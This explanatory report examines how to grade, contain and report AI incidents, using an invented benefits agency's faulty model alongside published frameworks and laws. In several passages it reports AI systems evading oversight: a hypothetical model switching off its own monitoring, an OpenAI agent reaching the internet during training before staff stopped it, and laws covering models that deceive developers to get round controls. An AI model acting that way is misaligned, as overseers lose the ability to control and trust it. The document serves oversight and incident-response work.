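Software companies usually have four or five classes, with 1 as the worst. The agency's scale might look like this, with invented details.

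| Class | Typical outage | Who gets the alert | Who may stop the system | Who else must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole service is down, or data is lost | Engineer on call and head of claims, at any hour | Engineer on call, without asking | Agency director and oversight body |
| 2 | A main function fails for many users | Engineer on call, at any hour | Head of claims or her deputy | Affected claimants and the software company |
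| 3 | A minor function fails, or staff can work around the fault | The responsible team, in working hours | Nobody, as the team repairs it while the service runs | Help desk |
| 4 | A page loads slowly or looks wrong | Whoever picks up the ticket | Nobody | Nobody |

The column on stopping the system probably saves the most time, because an engineer who expects blame for halting a public service will look for a manager first. If the system wrongly refuses money to 30 people an hour, 60 people will be refused during a two-hour search.

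### Why a scale for outages fits AI badly

An outage is fairly easy to grade because engineers can count the users who lost service, and most of the harm ends when service returns. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholds from the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, more than 24 hours, at least two member states, and a financial impact above €100,000.

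The faulty update causes no outage. It wrongly refuses 5% of claims, which is half the percentage threshold for users, and it affects 1,200 people, far below the threshold of 100,000. If each of them lost €640 a month, like the claimant in case 20817, the total would be €768,000 a month. But the claimants would bear that loss, and an agency that counted only its own costs would record a saving.

Some harm comes late, for example when a claimant loses her flat months after the agency has closed the incident. Harm can also be too widely spread to identify in any one person. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a report that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the result. These recommendations may well have harmed public debate, but it is unclear whether they harmed any individual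 viewer.

Severity also depends on whether repeated incidents are scored singly or together. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. One image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while all of them together would score 4 or 5. A model that switches off its own monitoring may have hurt nobody yet, so on an outage scale the incident would rank as low as a slow web page.

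### What a scale can measure

Staff usually class an incident first by the kind of harm, because this determines what evidence they need, and then by the number of people affected. The agency should count people rather than errors, since one wrongful refusal can leave a family of five without income.

Reversibility is hard to score because some effects of an incident can be undone while others can't. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four stages: containing the failure, regaining control, restoring the technical system and restoring society to its earlier state. The agency could stop the refusals in minutes, reinstall the old model the same day and pay the arrears within a week, but still be unable to undo an eviction.

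Whether the harm is continuing mainly affects how urgent the incident is. Potential harm needs a separate score from actual harm so that a near miss isn't classed as trivial. The system's capability matters because it affects how much damage the same misbehaviour can do. An agent that ignores an instruction is more worrying if it can make payments than if it can only sort files.

Sidhu and colleagues note a proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that adds three dimensions of severity: frequency, whether anyone can remedy the harm, and "optionality", roughly whether people could have avoided the system. Benefit claimants could not avoid it, because they have no other agency to apply to. Gomez and colleagues would also adjust severity for vulnerable victims. They leave out intent, because responders can rarely establish it at the start and need to respond either way.

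### The worst score or the sum?

The agency has to turn several scores into one class, either by taking the worst score or by adding the scores up. The table shows both methods for three invented events, with each dimension scored from 1 to 5. As on most research scales, 5 is the worst, so Level 5 corresponds to Class 1, Level 4 to Class 2, Level 3 to Class 3, and Levels 1 and 2 to Class 4. For the sum, 6 to 10 points make Level 1, 11 to 15 make Level 2, and so on up to 30.

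| Dimension | Faulty update, on Wednesday evening | Chatbot's medical advice leads to one death | Frontier model switches off its monitoring, without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Number affected | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Continuing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Potential harm | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Worst score** | **Level 4** | **Level 5** | **Level 5** |
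| **Sum** | **17, Level 3** | **15, Level 2** | **14, Level 2** |

Classing incidents by their worst score puts the faulty update in Class 2, and the head of claims can stop the refusals that evening. Adding the scores together puts it in Class 3, and the refusals continue while the team looks for a repair. The sum also puts a death in the same class as a slow web page, because low scores on four dimensions offset the two high ones.

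Adding ratings also has a mathematical weakness, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a 3 for lost money as equal to a 3 for lost privacy. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the severity ratings in one large set of incident data as ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without fixing the distances between them. Mylius, who developed the rating tool behind those data, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a level in one category of harm equals the same level in another.

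Using the worst score can mislead as well. A spelling mistake on every refusal letter might get a 5 for the number affected, so the agency should count people only where there is real harm. The method also gives no extra weight to incidents that score high on several dimensions. When Gomez and colleagues graded the Grok images and a set of cases of psychological harm from chatbots, both scored Level 3 in several categories, but their framework had no way to combine these scores into a higher level. The agency could take the worst score and raise it by one level when at least three dimensions share it. The faulty update would then stay at Level 4 even after the refusals had stopped.

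### Published scales

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) has three terms for actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) and two for potential harm (hazard and serious hazard). An incident involves injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The terms help sort reports, but they don't specify whom the agency should alert.

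The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* rates harm on five levels: Negligible, Minor, Moderate, Severe and Critical. Harm is Moderate if it injures people without killing them or "materially" affects financial interests or civil liberties. It is Severe if it kills or gravely injures a small number of people, or significantly disrupts such interests on a regional or national scale. Two careful annotators could disagree about the 1,200 refusals, since "materially" and "significantly" are matters of opinion. Annotators rated 46 incidents Negligible and six Severe, and marked 16 as unclear.

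This scale gives a near miss the same level it would have received if the harm had occurred. This keeps near misses visible, but the level alone doesn't show whether anyone was hurt; a separate field records that.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the incidents in the same database across 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Because it rates incidents individually, it does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. Mylius gave the model only a structured list of the reported harms, because commentary in news articles had caused it to rate incidents wrongly. Spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and two points could separate Class 4 from Class 2 at the agency. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as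 two human experts agree with each other.

### A procedure for escalation

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework for the narrower purpose of deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order. The table applies them to the faulty update.

| Criterion | Question | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the event, and how certain is this? | Yes, if the old model accepts the same claims |
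| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did the model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Do other events share the root cause? | Yes, so assessors grade all 1,200 refusals together |
| 5. Harm | What kind is it, and does it reach Level 4 (Severe) or 5 (Catastrophic)? | Financial loss, probably Level 3 |
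| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to coordinate? | No |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that others share? | No, the harm occurred |

The three outcomes are "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. The faulty update would probably end in "discard". That is reasonable for a problem inside one country's benefits system, but the agency itself should not ignore the problem. If agencies abroad used the same model, "alert" would fit better.

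The researchers drew 27 candidate dimensions from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and were practical to assess. They then worked through the criteria for ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point, and varied details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents were classed as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

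The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It was less convincing for cumulative harm. The researchers report that the Grok images and the psychological harm escalated at the severity criterion once assessors grouped the cases, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's quantified descriptions. The escalation therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement. The framework's designers graded only ten incidents, and did so themselves, so the test cannot show whether other assessors would reach the same outcomes.

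Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious mental distress. Classing that number as an incident would mean a permanent alert, but otherwise nobody would respond. They propose agreeing on categories of harm, monitoring them continuously and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses. The agency's daily sample already works this way, because it tolerates a background rate of wrongful refusals.

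### Following trends

A rising rate can be hard to recognise from incident reports, because the number of reports grows when AI becomes more dangerous, but also when more people use it or journalists pay more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. An analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For the agency, the question could be "Among valid claims that the model screens, how many does it wrongly refuse per month?"

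The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and compares their growth. If exposure and harm per exposure both rise, the trend is "escalating". If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, it is "mitigating". A "concentrating" trend means that fewer people face the risk but each faces more of it, and a "receding" trend means that neither measure is getting worse. When the data are too weak, the analyst labels the trend "unclassifiable".

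In the main test, the researchers examined US conversations in which users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that harmful ones, in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third, they classed the trend as mitigating. However, they calculated only a 59% probability that this label was correct, and their estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The result for driverless cars was firmer because US companies must report crashes. Recorded crashes rose from 537 to 1,021, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The method could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, because attackers do not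 report their failures.

Interviews with 42 specialists helped shape the framework, and 90% of 44 survey respondents thought its aims were needed. This is evidence of demand for the framework, but it reveals little about its accuracy. The researchers also warn that a trend can be "mitigating" even when the number of victims is large and growing, and that the method misses a spike within a period. A yearly comparison might barely show the agency's one bad week, so trends can supplement severity classes but not replace them.

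### Do raters agree?

If two duty managers put the same event in different classes, the response depends on who is on duty. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Engineers agree well about the causes of failures. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), independent labels for the root causes of 31 failures had a kappa of 0.89. Agreement about harm is lower. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.58 for flags marking a plausible worst case when reports could not confirm the harm. In a study by Mengesha and colleagues, people deciding whether a report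 matched a monitoring question had average kappas of 0.56 and 0.68 on two topics. A language model agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. The researchers give no agreement figures for severity.

Potential harm seems hardest to grade. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 19% of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views of what an AI should do in such conversations, so a clearer rubric would not resolve the disagreement.

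Clear rubrics help elsewhere. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in medical notes written by AI, compared a physician's grades with those of two AI graders acting together. The physician's grades matched the AI grades on 14 of 20 items and never differed by more than one grade. However, the physician had written the rubric, and agreed with only three of the seven critical grades that the AI graders gave.

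*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports the most promising result. Eight people assessed security threats to a payment system for AI agents by answering 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. Pairs of raters arrived at the same band 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and an incident in progress is messier than a list of threats. The agency could still copy the method by asking the duty manager how many people have lost money, how much, and whether the incident is still happening, then letting a fixed rule assign the class. A bad rule would produce the wrong class every time, but the agency could find and correct it.

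### One incident or 1,200?

Sidhu and colleagues list two unsettled questions that can change an incident's class: when repeated failures count as one incident, and where a near miss ends. Each of the 1,200 wrongful refusals might be Class 4 on its own, because it affects one household and the agency can pay the arrears, but together they are Class 2. An agency that logs them separately could therefore never trigger an urgent response.

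Databases handle repetition differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any lawsuits that follow, as one incident. The editors of the AI Incident Database have proposed recording "variants", which share a known incident's causes, systems and type of harm. The OECD's automated monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage can appear as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

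Grouping by root cause suits the agency, because one repair will end all the refusals. But the grouped incident needs start and end dates. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the Dutch childcare benefits scandal began, or when its harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. The agency could use the date the faulty model was installed as the start, and record two end dates, one for the last wrongful refusal and one for the last payment of arrears. It should also keep a record for each claimant, so that grouping does not hide anyone's case.

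The boundary of a near miss is partly arbitrary. If a caseworker catches a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out, most people would call it a near miss. If she reverses it two hours after the claimant reads the letter, the claimant has lost no money but may have been frightened. Paeth and colleagues note that it is inherently difficult to know whether such intangible harm occurred. The agency could draw the line at when the letter is sent. Any such line would misclassify some cases of distress, but two assessors could apply this one from the same records. A near miss should still get a class based on its potential harm, because the caseworker may not catch the errors from the next faulty update.

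### The incentive to grade low

A high severity class brings more work and publicity, and perhaps a regulator's involvement. The person choosing the class often manages the system that failed, and so has an obvious reason to choose a lower one. How often this happens with AI incidents is unclear, since outsiders rarely see the internal grades. Allmendinger and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. These omissions were often legal, because securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The researchers suggest that companies would disclose more if public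 authorities held them accountable for such harms, because the harms would then cost them money.

One remedy is to skip grading for a few kinds of event. Under World Health Organization rules, countries must report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues take the same approach to leaked model weights and similar events in their third criterion. They also argue for mandatory reporting, because developers can see dangerous behaviour early but have the least incentive to report it, while those who could assess the harm cannot see what triggered it.

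Sidhu and colleagues would also have reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which makes it harder to present a guess of "about ten people" as a finding. They would bar software that filters out repetitive alerts from hiding any in a high-severity category. Some filtering is necessary because staff stop taking alarms seriously when there are too many. For the same reason, the agency can't put every incident in Class 1.

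It could instead start with the higher class whenever two graders disagree, and let someone outside the claims department lower it with a written reason. The AI graders in *One note in three* settled disagreements at the lower grade, which is sensible for avoiding an exaggerated error count but would delay help in an emergency. An outside reviewer could also regrade a random 59 of the agency's Class 4 incidents. If none belonged in a higher class, the agency could be 95% confident that it had graded fewer than 1 in 20 of its Class 4 incidents too low. The reviewer should also sample ordinary complaints, because the agency can most easily under-grade an incident by not logging it as one.

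## How quickly must an incident be contained and reported?

An incident's severity class determines who must act, but an operational standard also needs a separate time limit for each step of the response. A promise to "respond within a day" is ambiguous because it could mean that an engineer will read the alarm, that the system will stop, or that a regulator will receive a report within that time.

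Suppose that a later update makes the benefits agency's model wrongly refuse 2% of claims, and that the model now runs day and night. Staff install the update at 07:00 on a Monday. The table shows invented times for each of the seven clocks in this incident.

| Clock | What ends it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first alarm | Tuesday, 19:00 |
| Acknowledgement | A named person takes charge | Tuesday, 19:10 |
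| Containment | The last wrongful refusal | Tuesday, 21:10, ten minutes after the order to stop |
| Notice to an authority | The oversight body receives a first report | Friday, 12:00 |
| Notice to those affected | Claimants learn that their refusals were wrong | The following Wednesday |
| Public disclosure | The agency publishes what happened | After two weeks |
| Final report | The oversight body learns the cause, the harm and the repairs | After six weeks |

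An organisation can detect and acknowledge an incident quickly but still be slow to contain it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times for a training run in September 2026. An alarm went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got a query out to the internet, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first query. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later.

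### When does the clock start?

The agency has promised to inform its oversight body within three days. If the three days run from the event, they end on Thursday at 07:00. If they run from when the agency became aware of it, at Tuesday's alarm, they end on Friday at 19:00. If they run from classification, and the duty manager doesn't classify the incident until the following Monday at 09:00, they end on Thursday of that week, a week after the earliest deadline.

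Counting the deadline from the event gives an organisation a reason to look for faults, because late detection leaves it less time to report. But the deadline can expire before anyone knows there is something to report. The unlawful cancellations in Australia ran for about 17 months before outside lawyers spotted them, so any deadline of days or weeks from the event would have been impossible to meet.

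Most laws count from awareness or discovery instead. This is fairer, but an agency that never samples its model's decisions can stay unaware for months without missing a deadline. Organisations that do monitor their systems can also learn of an incident long after it happens. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the last six months. Taken literally, a clock based on awareness would have started more than four months after the earliest incident.

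"Awareness" needs a definition too. If a claimant complains on Monday afternoon and nobody reads the message until Wednesday, the agency could argue that it became aware on either day. European data-protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened, which leaves room for dispute about when it became certain. The agency could avoid this dispute by starting the deadline when its log records either a sample above the limit or the tenth similar complaint in a day, even if nobody has read the alert.

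If a reporting deadline runs only from when a firm classifies an incident, the firm can gain time by classifying it slowly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, tries to limit this by requiring a firm to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But a firm that recognises an incident as major only after the 24 hours have passed gets four hours from that point, so the supervisor still has to judge whether the delay was honest.

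### Which delay does the most harm?

The faulty update wrongly refuses 2% of 600 claims, or 12 people an hour. If the harm continues at a steady rate, the number of people harmed is

refusals per hour × (detection time + decision time + stopping time).

For the agency, this is 12 × (36 + 2 + 1/6), or about 458 people.

| Stage | Time taken | People wrongly refused | People spared by halving the time |
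|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 36 hours | 432 | 216 |
| Deciding to stop | 2 hours | 24 | 12 |
| Stopping | 10 minutes | 2 | 1 |

The agency should therefore work on detection before it buys a faster switch. Its daily sample of 300 claims exposes a 2% fault on about 85% of days, so finding the fault takes 1.2 samples on average, or about 28 hours, plus the time caseworkers take to check the claims. A second daily sample would cut the average to about 14 hours and spare about 170 people. It would add 50 hours of work a day if two caseworkers each spend five minutes on every claim. The agency could reduce this work by taking the second sample only in the week after an update, when a new fault is most likely.

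In OpenAI's case, the agent was online for roughly 162 minutes, about 147 of them after a member of staff had acknowledged the alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's newer controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If staff had given such an order as soon as they acknowledged September's alarm, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes.

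The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and find someone willing to give the order. At the benefits agency, a 35-second switch would spare about two people compared with the ten-minute one. The faster switch matters much more where a system can do great damage in a minute, for example by copying a database or attacking another company's computers.

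Stan describes a US bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down. A rival bill would leave companies in control of the switch. In September, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. Regular drills would show how long a full shutdown takes.

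The formula counts people but not how long each goes without money. If the agency stops the refusals on Tuesday but takes a month to reopen the claims, 458 households lose a month's income, and some could lose their homes. Claimants who are notified early can ask for emergency help or appeal while the agency is still investigating.

Reporting the incident to an authority can protect people elsewhere, though it doesn't help these 458 people, since the agency has already stopped the refusals. Suppose a second agency of the same size has installed the same update and hasn't noticed the fault. If the authority passes warnings on at once, a report after 24 hours instead of 15 days would prevent 14 days of wrongful refusals there, sparing 4,032 people.

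### What the law requires

The table gives the main reporting deadlines in the legal texts as of December 2026. It includes DORA and the EU's NIS2 Directive on computer network security for comparison.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for providers it supervises | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
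| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Applies |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident that involves such a model | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same | Voluntary, for signatories |
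| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | When the developer learns of it or has reason to believe that it happened | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
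| NIS2 | Significant security incident | Awareness | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; a final report one month after that | National cyber response team or authority | Applies through national law |
| DORA | Major computer incident at a financial firm | Classification and awareness | 4 hours from classification and 24 from awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the update | Financial supervisor | Applies |

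The 2-, 10- and 15-day periods in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities. If a deployer waited a week to tell the provider, the provider could fairly argue that its reporting period started only when it was told. The words "where applicable" leave unclear whether the period runs from the date the deployer became aware of the incident or the date the provider did.

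The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is unclear whether 458 wrongful refusals would qualify. Lost income isn't damage to health or property in the ordinary sense, and benefit rules are mostly national law. The agency's best reason to report would be that the refusals breached an EU duty on fundamental rights, for example by falling mainly on disabled claimants. The agency might need weeks of analysis to find that out, and the reporting deadline is 15 days.

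The agency has no such deadline for now, because the EU has postponed Article 73 along with other rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission was still preparing its guidance on reporting serious incidents when it proposed the delay in 2025.

The amendments also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now exclusively supervises AI systems whose provider also provides the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive the serious incident reports for them. If the software company had built the benefits system on its own general-purpose model, it might have to report to the AI Office, while the agency would deal with a national authority.

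California's definition is narrower and mostly concerns disasters. TensorFeed, a technology website, notes that SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or injury
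- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone is hurt. New York's law uses a similar definition but allows a fifth of the time for reporting. Neither law would cover the benefits update unless the harm reached a catastrophic scale, no matter how many people were refused benefits.

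NIS2 wouldn't clearly cover it either. The directive defines an incident by damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The model gave wrong answers, but the agency's service stayed available and nobody broke into it. A lawyer could argue that false entries such as "income statement missing" damage the integrity of the data, but the directive is mainly aimed at attacks and outages.

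Events with no measurable harm are hard to place under any of these rules. In 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI nevertheless filed a report with the European Commission, which hasn't disclosed when the report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". Hennis adds that the Act doesn't mention near misses, while the Code mentions them three times, as information for risk assessments and as a reason to revise those assessments. A developer that follows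 the Code has to track near misses even though it needn't report them.

None of the AI rules in the table sets a deadline for telling the people harmed, although NIS2 and DORA require organisations to inform customers "without undue delay" in some cases. The AI rules also set no number of hours for containment. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require a deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, but the Act sets no deadline for this. If the agency let the refusals continue for the full 15 days it has to report, it would wrongly refuse 4,320 people. Its own four-hour limit for stopping the model is therefore much more useful to claimants than the legal reporting deadline.

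### What the AI companies have promised

OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September 2026. It covers misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, such as hiding a mistake. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks.

| Track | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|
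| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | Longer, with no fixed limit |

With weekends, six business days amount to at least eight calendar days, and 12 to at least 16. The shorter period is well inside the 15 days that California allows. The framework's main advantage over the law is that OpenAI's reports go to the public rather than to authorities. The framework also covers events that hurt nobody. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating.

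OpenAI decides which cases qualify and how much investigation each one needs. An embarrassing case could stay on the slow track for months, and security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details about any case. If the six days start when a team assigns a case to a track, an unassigned case has no deadline. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them, but senior leaders may have their own reasons to keep it quiet. An outside reviewer who could see every flagged case, including rejected ones, could check whether OpenAI was selecting them fairly.

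OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard for disclosing misalignment that involves neither a security breach nor serious harm. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no framework "with explicit disclosure standards". The Next Web qualified a similar statement by OpenAI, pointing out that the company had signed the EU Code, which sets reporting deadlines of 5 and 15 days. But those deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm.

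OpenAI's public rules for containing incidents are less specific. The framework it published in May outlines an internal response plan, under which alarms can come from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff then determine the incident's severity, contain it and report it "within the required deadlines", but the outline sets no times of its own for any of these steps. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, similarly lists incident reporting with timelines that depend on severity.

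Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU Code, and California's law covers both, so they have deadlines for reporting to authorities. Neither appears to have published a timetable like OpenAI's for telling the public about misalignment, or said how quickly it can halt a model. Anthropic publishes its risk reports periodically, so they set no deadline for disclosing a particular incident. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it sets no time limit.

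### Fast reports or accurate ones?

A short deadline forces an organisation to report before it understands what happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that a timeline that assumes a finished analysis of causes will lead to premature, unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on reporters. The Forum has an interest in longer deadlines, because its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file these reports. But the problem is real. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, started with about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

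The benefits agency would have the same difficulty on Tuesday evening. Caseworkers have found, say, six wrongful refusals in a sample of 300. The model has made 21,600 decisions since the update, so if nearly all of those claims were valid, the best estimate is 432 wrongful refusals. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 930. The agency could still report accurately that evening by giving the range and marking it as an estimate, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend. If it reported 432 as a fact, it would probably have to correct the figure later.

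The Forum also objects that broad definitions produce so many reports that regulators miss the important ones. If the agency had to report every wrongful refusal separately, even a model with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% would produce 72 reports a day from this one agency. Reporting only breaches of the limit, with all related refusals in a single report, would remove nearly all of these. The Forum would have companies report near misses and weaker warning signs voluntarily. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but it lets companies choose which warnings to share, and they may withhold the most worrying ones to avoid embarrassment.

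A regulator also needs enough staff to act on the reports it receives because, as the Forum notes, a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. If the regulator takes two weeks to read a notice, a 24-hour deadline does little to help the second agency in the earlier example, and the first agency will have taken people away from the repair to write the notice.

The usual answer to these objections is staged reporting, which requires only what an organisation can know at each stage. Under NIS2, the 24-hour early warning must mainly indicate whether the incident may be malicious and whether it could affect other countries. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and the final report covers the likely root cause and the remedies. The AI Act will allow an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. Under the EU Code, an initial report is followed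 by updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

The benefits agency's first notice could give four facts: the model version, when it was installed, the type of claim affected and whether the refusals have stopped. Staff could write it in ten minutes, without a cause or a reliable count, and another agency could act on it immediately. A very short deadline makes most sense when harm is continuing or others use the same system. When the agency has stopped a fault that exists nowhere else, waiting a few more days for a better report does little harm, provided that the claimants have been told.

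Companies may also hesitate to file an early report because it could look like a confession. Hennis quotes the Code's statement that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. These protections make it easier to report an uncertain case, though the California exemption makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the state knew.

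Staged reporting works only if the later reports arrive. NIS2 requires a final report within a month of the 72-hour notice, or a progress report if the organisation is still handling the incident at that point. The Code's final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a developer that never declares an incident resolved has to file only its four-weekly updates. The agency could close this gap by requiring a final report six weeks after Tuesday's alarm that lists whatever is still unknown.

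## Who answers for a failure, and who checks?

Every deadline needs one person who answers for missing it and another who would notice if it were missed. Suppose the benefits agency had its full standard in place on Monday 5 October, when the faulty update began wrongly refusing 5% of claims. The table traces the failure through the chain, using invented times and job titles.

| Step | What happened | Owner | What the owner may decide alone |
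|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | By 17:00, caseworkers find 15 wrongful refusals in the daily sample of 300. The limit allows three | Head of claims | Nothing, as only the agency's director can relax the limit |
| Evidence | The log connects all 15 with model version 5.2, installed at 07:00 | Records manager, outside the claims department | To block any deletion of logs |
| Class | Class 2, at 17:20 | Duty manager | To raise the class, but not to lower it |
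| Clock | It started at 17:00. Automatic refusals must stop by 21:00, and the oversight body must hear by Thursday at 17:00 | Compliance officer | To send a first notice before anyone knows the cause |
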